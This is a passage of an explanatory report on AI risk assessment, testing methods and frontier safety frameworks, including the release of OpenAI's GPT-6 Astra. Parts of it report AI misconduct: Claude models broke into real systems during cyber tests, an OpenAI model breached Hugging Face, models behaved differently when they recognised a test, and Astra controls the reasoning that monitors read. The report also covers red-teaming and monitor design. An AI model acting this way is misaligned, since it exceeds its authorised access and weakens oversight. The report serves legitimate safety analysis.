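This was too much work to repeat for all nine scenarios, so the human experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human specialist reviewed its estimates of AI's effect.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage, most of all in phishing. None of the four quantities explained the increase in all seven. In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder the attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which excluded very damaging outcomes and lowered the average, so part of the reduction comes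 from the method.

Both humans and the language model estimated the ransomware scenario, so their results can be compared directly. The model's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. Combining all the estimates could make the humans' figure for the increase in damage more than ten times the model's.

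That is a serious problem for the eight scenarios that rest on simulated experts, although nobody knows whether the humans were closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues suggest using the results to compare risks and set priorities, and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The model may be most useful for showing where experts disagree. Two people who argue about whether AI makes cybercrime "much worse" can find that they agree about success rates and differ only about how many new attackers there will be.

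Risk models could eventually let companies and regulators set limits based on the harm an AI system is expected to cause instead of what it can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes this for cyber risk, using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that record how the probability of each event depends on others. The networks are easy to update with new evidence, but in their standard form they can't represent feedback, such as defenders changing tactics after an attack.

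### How accurate experts have been

There is very little evidence on whether experts can forecast harms from AI. The closest large test is of forecasts about AI progress, made in a 2022 tournament by 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers.

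The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. Across four questions about AI test results, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 percent.

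The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, which supports asking a group instead of one adviser. But accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to people's views on the risk of global catastrophe by 2100, so short-term accuracy doesn't indicate whose views on long-term risk to believe.

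Forecasting harm is harder than forecasting test scores, because harm also depends on what criminals, users and defenders do. An expert who underestimates AI progress will tend to underestimate the risk from future systems, but could also overestimate how quickly criminals adopt them.

An insurer can check a flood model against records of floods, but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of predicting them. Analysts can still vary each input to see how much the model's result changes. If it changes little, an error in that input matters less, though the result can still be wrong.

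### Impact assessments

In an impact assessment, the organisation considers who a system will affect and how. The assessment is usually a written questionnaire or report, and it often covers benefits as well as harms. The medication tool, for example, affects patients with incomplete records, such as recent immigrants. An overall average could hide the tool's error rate for these patients, as it could for the returning carers in the hiring example.

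ISO and IEC published a general guide to AI impact assessment, ISO/IEC 42005, in May 2025. Its listed contents include when to do an assessment, who approves it, thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, unintended uses, foreseeable misuse, the people directly affected and an example template (ISO/IEC, 2025). The guide can make an assessment more complete, but the organisation still judges its own results.

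Canada uses a more mechanical method, a scored questionnaire. Federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* when they begin to design an automated decision system and again before they put it into use, and they must publish the final results. The 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points, and the 41 questions about mitigation carry up to 77. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points may deduct 15 percent from its risk score. The final risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels the system is assigned.

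Suppose a department scores 90 points for risk and 61 for mitigation. That is 79 percent of the mitigation points, just too few for a deduction from the risk score, so its result is 90 out of 169, or 53 percent, which puts the system at Level III, "high impact". With one more mitigation point, the department gets the deduction, its risk score falls to 76.5, and the result is 45 percent, which is Level II. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a human must make the final decision at the two highest levels, III and IV. One point on the questionnaire can determine whether that requirement applies.

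Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, a rule that is harder to defend. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on the risk questions a department can get a lower risk score by knowing less about its own system.

The Canadian tool still has clear strengths. Outsiders can check the published answers, and departments must update them when a system's functions or scope change. It is less certain that this improves decisions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's register of government AI systems, notes that how well impact assessments work depends on institutional incentives and on how agencies carry them out.

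The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has its own non-binding method, HUDERIA, for assessing effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The first part of its detailed model, described in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), helps users identify risks by collecting information about a system's context, design and deployment.

*Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) reports a pilot of this first part on a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes from genetic data. The HUDERIA questions gave the team a systematic, legally grounded way to sort the risks. The team used AI to draft sample answers, but a balanced assessment still needed considerable human input, which suggests that organisations should not rely on a chatbot alone to fill in the form.

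*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) criticises an earlier proposal for HUDERIA for adding a severity score to a likelihood score. If both scales ran from 1 to 4, a grave but unlikely violation would score 5 (4 + 1), and so would a trivial but near-certain one (1 + 4). Adding the scores hides the difference between the two, just as multiplying scores does in FMEA.

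### Rare events, unforeseen uses and harms spread across society

Average damage estimates can obscure the risk of rare disasters. Suppose an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, the same as for a problem that causes $10 million of damage every year, but few governments would treat the two alike. An expert asked for a typical figure might also leave out the disaster completely. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their model and suggest estimating extreme outcomes separately. They add that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that damage will exceed a certain amount.

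The risk from a completely new kind of attack is even harder to estimate. The method multiplies the number of attackers today by an estimated increase. If nobody attempts the attack today, the result is zero whatever the increase, so an analyst would have to invent a starting figure with no history to support it.

Some safeguards don't require estimating how likely a failure is. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects strategies for unexpected events, such as building in a margin of safety, making a system fail harmlessly and dividing it into compartments so that damage can't spread. The hospital could block every dose above a fixed maximum and use the tool on only one ward at first. These measures also protect against failures that nobody listed, although a maximum dose won't stop the tool from choosing the wrong drug.

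No method can anticipate every use of a system, because a team can list only the uses it thinks of. The hospital can restrict the tool to its stated purpose and repeat the assessment before allowing a new use. Both steps are much harder for the provider of a general-purpose model, whose customers keep finding new uses.

These methods can also easily miss harms spread across society. The cyber model counts only economic damage, and Jackson and colleagues leave job losses and algorithmic bias outside their scope. Canada's questionnaire does cover communities and ecosystems, but each department assesses its own project. HUDERIA includes effects on democracy, but critics of the earlier proposal doubt that anyone can define a baseline level of democracy or measure how far one AI system changes it.

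Suppose the medication tool slightly favours one antibiotic. Every order is medically reasonable, so no pharmacist objects and an FMEA team finds no failure to score. But if 500 hospitals adopt the tool, doctors across the country may overuse that antibiotic until bacteria become resistant to it. No hospital could see the overuse in its own records. The provider could see it by adding up the prescriptions from all its customers, but it would have to think of doing so before resistance appeared.

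## Testing an AI system against a standard

Laws and standards require AI systems to be "robust", "accurate" or "fair". Nobody can measure these qualities directly, so a tester has to replace each with something countable. The meaning of a test result depends largely on how well the tester does this.

### From a requirement to a test

A test needs a property (the specific behaviour the tester wants to see), a metric that puts a number on it, a data set of cases to try, a threshold, and a decision rule for turning the result into a pass or a fail. For the CV-screening tool, with its ceiling of 8 percent, the tester might fill these in as follows:

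| | "Fair" | "Robust" |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The tool rarely rejects qualified people returning from caring leave | The decision doesn't depend on a CV's layout or spelling |
| Metric | Share of these people wrongly rejected | Share of decisions that change when only layout or spelling changes |
| Data set | CVs of returning carers whom independent recruiters judged qualified | Real CVs, each with several altered copies |
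| Threshold | 8 percent | 2 percent |
| Decision rule | Pass only if the 95% upper bound is no higher than 8 percent | Pass only if the 95% upper bound is no higher than 2 percent |

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes two tests for bias in its voluntary *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a guide to testing products built on large language models. Parity testing compares error rates between groups, so for a hiring tool, somebody has to establish which applicants were qualified. Perturbation testing changes one detail, such as "female" to "male" on an otherwise identical CV, and checks whether the decision changes. The tester doesn't need to know the right decision, but the test only catches bias linked to details the tester thinks of changing.

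In one of IMDA's case studies, the testing firm Asenion examined a Taiwanese product that scores job candidates' interview answers. The testers invented candidates who gave identical answers and differed only in gender and race. They then applied the US "four-fifths rule", under which a group's success rate may indicate bias if it is below 80 percent of the reference group's.

The four-fifths rule would not have revealed the problem in the CV tool. Before retraining, the tool accepted 85 percent of qualified returning carers and 94 percent of qualified applicants overall. The first rate is 90 percent of the second, so the tool comfortably passed the four-fifths rule even though it far exceeded the company's own ceiling.

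The type of threshold also depends on the risk. IMDA recommends "hard gates" for the worst outcomes, such as help with terrorism, where a single test failure is too many. For other risks, a company can compare its product with human performance or an earlier version. Litmus, a service that Singapore's government agencies use to test their chatbots, has 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95 percent of responses to be safe. A chatbot could therefore give 80 unsafe answers and still meet the threshold, although even one failure on a high-stakes matter requires an investigation.

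IMDA tells companies to set thresholds before testing, but allows them to relax a threshold afterwards if they document the evidence for doing so. Relaxing a threshold is reasonable when another safeguard will catch the errors. It's also an easy way to turn a fail into a pass, so a customer should ask to see both the original and final thresholds.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a tester runs *n* trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%, so the result is still compatible with 10,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

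As good practice, IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. By the same formula, the failure rate could still be as high as 6 percent after 50 clean answers, and 1.5 percent after 200. Tests of this size can find common faults with little effort, but they are likely to miss rare ones. Detecting a failure rate of 0.01 percent with 99.99 percent confidence takes about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that IMDA estimates. With 10,000 prompts, the tester has only a 63 percent chance of seeing even one failure.

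The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent real use, and that the marking is correct. Three hundred rewordings of one question are much weaker evidence than 300 different questions. Testers often use a second language model to mark the answers, and if that model misses half of the bad ones, 300 trials with no detected failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to 2 percent instead of 1.

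When some trials do fail, the tester has to work out a margin of error. Suppose the 7 percent error rate for returning carers came from a test with 400 qualified carers, of whom the tool wrongly rejected 28. The margin is:

1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 / 400) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points

The true rate could plausibly be from 4.5 to 9.5 percent, so this test can't show that the tool meets the 8 percent ceiling. A company that accepted the risk on this evidence would be accepting it too early.

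The company only needs to rule out a rate above 8 percent, so it can use a one-sided 95% bound, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645. Getting the margin down to one point would still take about 1,760 qualified carers, and the tool handles only 1,000 a year. Even with 1,760 cases, a tool with a true rate of exactly 7 percent would fail about half the time, because chance would push the observed rate above 7 percent. Improving the tool may be easier, since an observed rate of 5 percent would need only about 143 cases.

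### Benchmarks, red-teaming and field trials

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is one of the best-known safety benchmarks. Testers give a model prompts from 12 categories of harm, including violent crime, hate and self-harm, and count the unacceptable responses. The public version has 100 prompts per category, so a model with a perfect score in one category could still fail on 3 percent of similar prompts. MLCommons makes the full set of 24,000 prompts available on request.

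Project Moonshot, a free testing program from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, includes nine of the 12 categories. In the foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, a user chooses a test and the number of prompts, and the program turns the final score into a grade from A to E. A manager can read the grade quickly, but it is much weaker evidence if it comes from 20 prompts rather than 2,000.

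The questions in a benchmark are only a sample. In its report AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its "generalised accuracy" on the wider range of questions like them. Buyers usually care about generalised accuracy, which is less certain because different questions could have given a different score. NIST used 22 language models and three popular benchmarks to show how a statistical model can estimate generalised accuracy, its uncertainty and the difficulty of each question.

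In red-teaming, people or programs look for ways to make a system misbehave. The British firm Advai did this for CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that uses AI to check suspected scams. According to IMDA, the testers started with prompts from public benchmarks, including 300 from one and 100 from another, and then wrote 386 attacks tailored to CheckMate, some imitating real scams. They needed the tailored attacks to find weaknesses specific to the service.

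Red-teaming is good for finding failures but not for estimating how often they occur. The attackers choose their prompts because they expect them to work, so the 3/*n* formula doesn't apply. If a team fails to break a system in two weeks, a reader needs to know how skilled the team was and what it tried.

Both methods can miss problems that arise from how people use a system. For example, a busy recruiter may read only the top 30 applications, which a tester would discover only by watching recruiters at work. NIST's ARIA programme therefore combines model testing and red-teaming with field tests in which people use the system in realistic conditions, as GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* explains. Field tests are slower and involve fewer cases, so they complement the larger tests.

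Testing continues after release. IMDA recommends running a small repeat test at regular intervals, adding test cases when users report problems that the old ones didn't cover, and repeating the original tests after a significant change, such as a new underlying model. Monitoring also gives testers a sample of what users really ask, which they lack before release.

### Public test programmes in 2026

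Singapore has built one of the most complete sets of public tools for testing AI systems. Its AI Verify programme includes a checklist based on 11 principles of AI governance and, since 2023, software that tests conventional AI models for fairness, explainability and robustness. In 2024, Singapore added Moonshot, a tool for testing language models.

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation then turned to testing whole applications, since a safe language model can still give wrong answers when a company connects it to outdated documents. The foundation says they began a pilot in February 2025 and by May had paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testers. The foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) lists the participants' requests, which included industry standards for what to test and how, and an accreditation scheme for testing.

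The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. A company and a tester agree on commercial terms, complete the tests and write a case study within three months, and the AI Verify Foundation publishes it. Participants do not receive regulatory approval. The case studies are useful as worked examples, but they are a poor guide to how often AI products fail, because companies volunteer for the programme and help write the reports.

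Singapore is also trying to turn its methods into an international standard. In April 2026 it proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard on benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind. If countries adopt it, results from different testers should become easier to compare.

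In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models itself, including the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It has also drafted AI 800-2, voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), used more than 500 runs of 14 models to argue that accuracy alone is not enough. An AI agent that succeeds in eight out of ten attempts may be useless for a task that must succeed every time.

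NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, published recommended practices in July. The practices don't cover red-teaming, how to build a test, or how to interpret the results. These tasks make up much of the work that requires judgement, so two competent testers can still reach different conclusions about the same product.

### A self-certified emotion recognition system

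*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) reports on a full cycle of testing, improving and retesting an AI system. The assessment used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire covering fairness, reliability, transparency, autonomy and control, safety and security, and data protection.

The system recognises emotions in faces. It was part of an art installation in which a film changes according to whether the viewer looks angry, afraid, calm or surprised. Its original software was no longer maintained, so the researchers built a close copy that they could modify.

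The copy was right 54 percent of the time, against 25 percent for random guessing among four emotions. Further tests showed that its average confidence in its answers was only about 27 percent, which means it gave the four emotions nearly equal probabilities. The earlier documentation reported accuracy but not this low confidence. The images also had no information on age, race or gender, which made it impossible to test for fairness.

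The researchers added images, used another AI program to label the people in them by demographic group, and trained a much larger model. Accuracy rose to 68 percent, above the 60 percent minimum, and confidence rose to 79 percent. They concluded that the system met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness.

The results for different groups make that conclusion hard to accept without qualification:

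| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Women | 69.8% |
| Men | 66.2% |
| Caucasian | nearly 70% |
| Asian | 67% |
| African-American | 62% |
| Aged 70 or over | 45.6% |

The oldest group falls far below the 60 percent minimum that the researchers applied to the system as a whole. They did not fix this because they found no more training images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience. They acknowledge that the problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses. They also judged the gap of almost eight points between racial groups "acceptable" without giving a numerical limit. A rule that stated the largest permitted gap for every group could have produced a different verdict.

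The improvement in accuracy from 54 to 68 percent is also less certain than it appears, because the researchers tested the new model on a different mix of images. Higher confidence is only good if it matches accuracy. If 79 percent is the new model's average confidence over all predictions, the model is overconfident, because that exceeds its 68 percent accuracy.

Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed their own system, that they covered only two of the six dimensions because of time, and that the catalogue cannot establish compliance with the EU AI Act. The study's best evidence is that the catalogue is useful as a development tool. It led the researchers to look for problems that a single accuracy figure did not show, and they fixed several.

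### An outside assessment of two real systems

A system can also pass its technical tests and still be a bad idea. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for outsiders to examine both how an organisation built an AI system and how the system performs, and uses "assurance" to mean this combination.

Their prototype has four parts. A table shows who is responsible for each stage of the system's life, from the original idea to monitoring. A set of interview questions covers everyone from executives to the people the system affects. The assessor then uses a "maturity matrix" to grade each aspect of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for the process and its outcome. Finally, a report template gives the whole system one of four ratings:

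1. The assessor did not have enough access to judge.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, without evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

The first rating is a good idea, and many tests lack it. An assessor who must choose between pass and fail may be tempted to pass a system because evidence of a problem is missing.

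The researchers tried the prototype on two tools. They interviewed four people about a tool that tags business documents at a large private firm, and seven about one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. At the firm, they learned that executives had wanted to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence the project was feasible. Nobody had adequately consulted the intended users, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user said there was no way to get concrete information about the tool's effects on people. Staff turnover had also left gaps in what each organisation knew about its system.

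A benchmark would not have revealed any of this. An early interview with users might have saved the firm the cost of the whole project, so the researchers recommend assessing systems at the idea stage.

The trial did not test the more ambitious half of the method. Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they couldn't check the outcomes that the matrix is supposed to grade. They also used interviews about the first system to design the matrix, which makes that system a weak test of it. Nobody has yet measured whether organisations that follow the method end up with better AI.

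Six experts in auditing and governance gave mostly favourable opinions of the method after a ten-minute presentation. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside assessment, arguing that internal teams know the business better. Others said the method was too general or fitted general-purpose AI poorly. Time is another obstacle, because each interview in the trials took one to two hours.

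### Why a system can pass and still fail in use

A metric sometimes fails to measure the intended property. For example, the labels in an emotion data set usually record how a face looks to someone else. A person can smile while angry, so a model could match every label without recognising what people feel. A chatbot can also get a perfect safety score by refusing every request, so IMDA recommends testing whether it still answers legitimate questions.

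Leaked test data can also inflate a score. Developers train language models on text from the internet, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. The model may then reproduce an answer without being able to solve a similar problem. NIST launched an evaluation programme in July 2026 that keeps its test data hidden from models beforehand, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports. Hiding the data solves this problem, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the quality of the questions.

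A test result applies to a particular version of a system in a particular setting. The emotion system might be good enough for an art installation whose visitors are mostly young, but the same result would not justify using it in a care home. A new system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a language model, can also change how the system behaves while the model stays the same. A test report should therefore identify the version of every component, including the system prompt.

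The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic found signs of this in its September 2026 study of its own models' conduct. One model was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. In a simulated copy of a cybersecurity incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

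It is unclear how well those figures predict behavior in real use. A model that thinks a scenario isn't real may act more recklessly than it would outside a test, or it may behave well because it expects to be graded. Running more trials of the same kind doesn't help, because they share the same bias. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic and compare the results with monitoring in real use, but neither step fully removes the doubt.

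### When testing causes harm

The simulated incident was based on a real one. Anthropic's study covers four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models were running without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

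Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing about 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). That review missed the fourth incident. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe. It has also commissioned METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate.

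The open connection was only part of the cause. Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to cause harm to complete their task. Its pre-release tests had not revealed how severe the problem was, because none had combined mixed evidence about whether the systems were real with a task that had no permitted solution.

A risk assessment of the tests themselves could have caught the weak point. The hazard was a model with hacking skills in an environment that might not be sealed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of that environment. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check the isolation before every evaluation and confirm that each task is solvable, since a model given an impossible task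 may look for a solution elsewhere. The partners must also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims that may be false. An automatic monitor should end any run that breaks those limits.

Monitors also need testing. When Anthropic tried several on the incident records, one type missed the most serious case because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated.

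Ordinary products need similar precautions on a smaller scale. A company testing its CV tool on real applications could accidentally send rejection letters to hundreds of people. Before the first run, someone should check that the test copy cannot send email.

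## How frontier AI companies manage the risk of severe harm

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, have to plan for severe harm. OpenAI, for example, plans for harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Most of these companies have published a frontier safety framework. In its framework, a company names dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It then tests its models and promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, they have since served as a foundation for laws in California,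 New York and the EU.

### From a threshold to a release decision

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was the hardest test so far of the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research, and it sets two thresholds for each area. A model at "High" would significantly increase an existing danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at "Critical" would create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.

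Before a release, staff run automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have the capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of four tests for the High threshold in biology:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
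| Correcting published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed the third threshold only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, a cautious choice because an attacker may find a way around them. With three of the four scores above their thresholds, OpenAI treated Astra as High. Astra did not reach the Critical threshold on any of four other tests, which covered biological design. OpenAI acknowledges that setting this threshold was difficult for three of those tests, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

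The cybersecurity decision took more judgement. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws, but it may have seen some of them in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore also had experts supervise Astra, without giving it hints, while it attacked widely used software. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official version. It also took over a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

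Irregular, an outside security firm, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results could have supported a case for rating Astra only High, so OpenAI's choice of the higher level counts in its favour.

Before OpenAI releases a model, a Safety Advisory Group made up of the company's own leaders reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether to go ahead. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

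OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for Astra, an unreleased model, and was pausing any work on it that did not meet stricter security rules. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a new monitoring system. If the monitor raises its most serious alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

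OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released Astra two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), only a limited set of organisations had access at first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days.

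OpenAI had some good evidence for its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for the previous model. In tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, the previous model tried 56 percent of the time and Astra never did.

However, the monitor relies partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and Astra has more control over that reasoning than its predecessor. When the UK AI Security Institute told both models to follow a constraint on their reasoning, Astra complied in 93 percent of samples and the older model in 48 percent. The institute did not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, so it could not say how well Astra would evade a monitor in practice. OpenAI responds that Astra is better behaved and has less to hide. That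 may be true, but it means the release depended more on the model's good behaviour and less on OpenAI's ability to catch bad behaviour.

It is also debatable whether OpenAI kept its own rule. For a Critical model, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far. On 18 August it was still rewriting the document, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, and some work on Astra was continuing under the new controls. The framework's wording leaves room to treat those controls as the missing standard, but also to object that OpenAI wrote the standard in a hurry, for a model it already had and wanted to sell.

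When OpenAI released the current version of its Preparedness Framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, called it clearly better than the old one. But the post objected that the sections on safeguards don't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. OpenAI has since published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 statement that arranges its safeguards by stage, from sandboxes during research to protections against misuse after release.

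### Why companies use thresholds instead of risk levels

A company could directly state how much risk it will tolerate. For example, it could promise that no model will add more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. To apply this rule, it would have to estimate how many people would attempt such an attack, how much the model would help them and how often its safeguards would fail. Such estimates can be far apart, as the cybercrime model by Murray and colleagues shows. A capability threshold is much easier to use, because staff can test for it before release and prepare safeguards when a model gets close.

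A threshold determines only when a company needs safeguards, not how effective they must be. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but doesn't define "sufficiently" with a number. Suppose two companies have the same threshold and each receives 1,000 dangerous requests. If one company's safeguards stop 99 percent and the other's stop 90 percent, 10 requests get through at the first and 100 at the second. Both could honestly report that they had reached the threshold and applied safeguards they considered sufficient.

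Thresholds are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and its help with AI research against what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024. A company using another baseline could judge the same model differently. Even within OpenAI, the threshold for severe harm varies. It is thousands of deaths or serious injuries in the Preparedness Framework, but more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident in a second framework written to satisfy new laws.

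Without a fixed level of tolerable risk, a company can also adjust its safeguards in response to competitors. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit OpenAI, but they tie its safeguards to a competitor's behaviour rather than to a level of harm the public might accept.

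In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed that a company first decide how much risk is tolerable and use that to help set its capability thresholds. The company would still base most day-to-day decisions on the capability thresholds, because risk estimates are too unreliable to use alone.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) goes further by proposing that companies pair each indicator of risk with an indicator of control. If a model's score on a hacking test reached a certain level, its safeguards would have to reach a matching level, chosen to keep the remaining risk within the company's stated tolerance. For instance, a company might promise that once a model can break into a hardened browser unaided, the company will release it only if skilled attackers can't defeat the safeguards in 1,000 hours.

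In its framework, OpenAI already tells staff to choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. But when the company announced Astra's 91.5 percent refusal rate, it didn't say what rate would have been too low. Publishing the required rate beforehand would take little effort, and it would let outsiders see whether OpenAI had met its own standard or lowered it.

### The EU's code of practice

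The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, but it gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides that detail. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code that year. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

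The chapter follows the same risk management cycle as the CV tool. A company that signs the chapter describes its version of the cycle in a framework and reports to the Commission's AI Office. It has to consider at least four dangers: weapons such as biological ones, cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people. For each danger, it should define tiers of risk in advance and leave a margin of safety, but it chooses the tiers itself, as the maker of the CV tool chose its 8 percent.

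OpenAI (2026) wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the code and a similar law in California, and released it on 28 May. The framework's top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word, so a threshold that OpenAI set voluntarily now helps to show that it is obeying the law.

The code has also changed what OpenAI covers. In 2025 the company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because the risk didn't fit its criteria. Harmful manipulation is one of the code's four dangers, so OpenAI's newer document covers the subject again, though thinly. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, has set no tiers and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. In the same document, it rules out deploying any model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, again without giving a figure.

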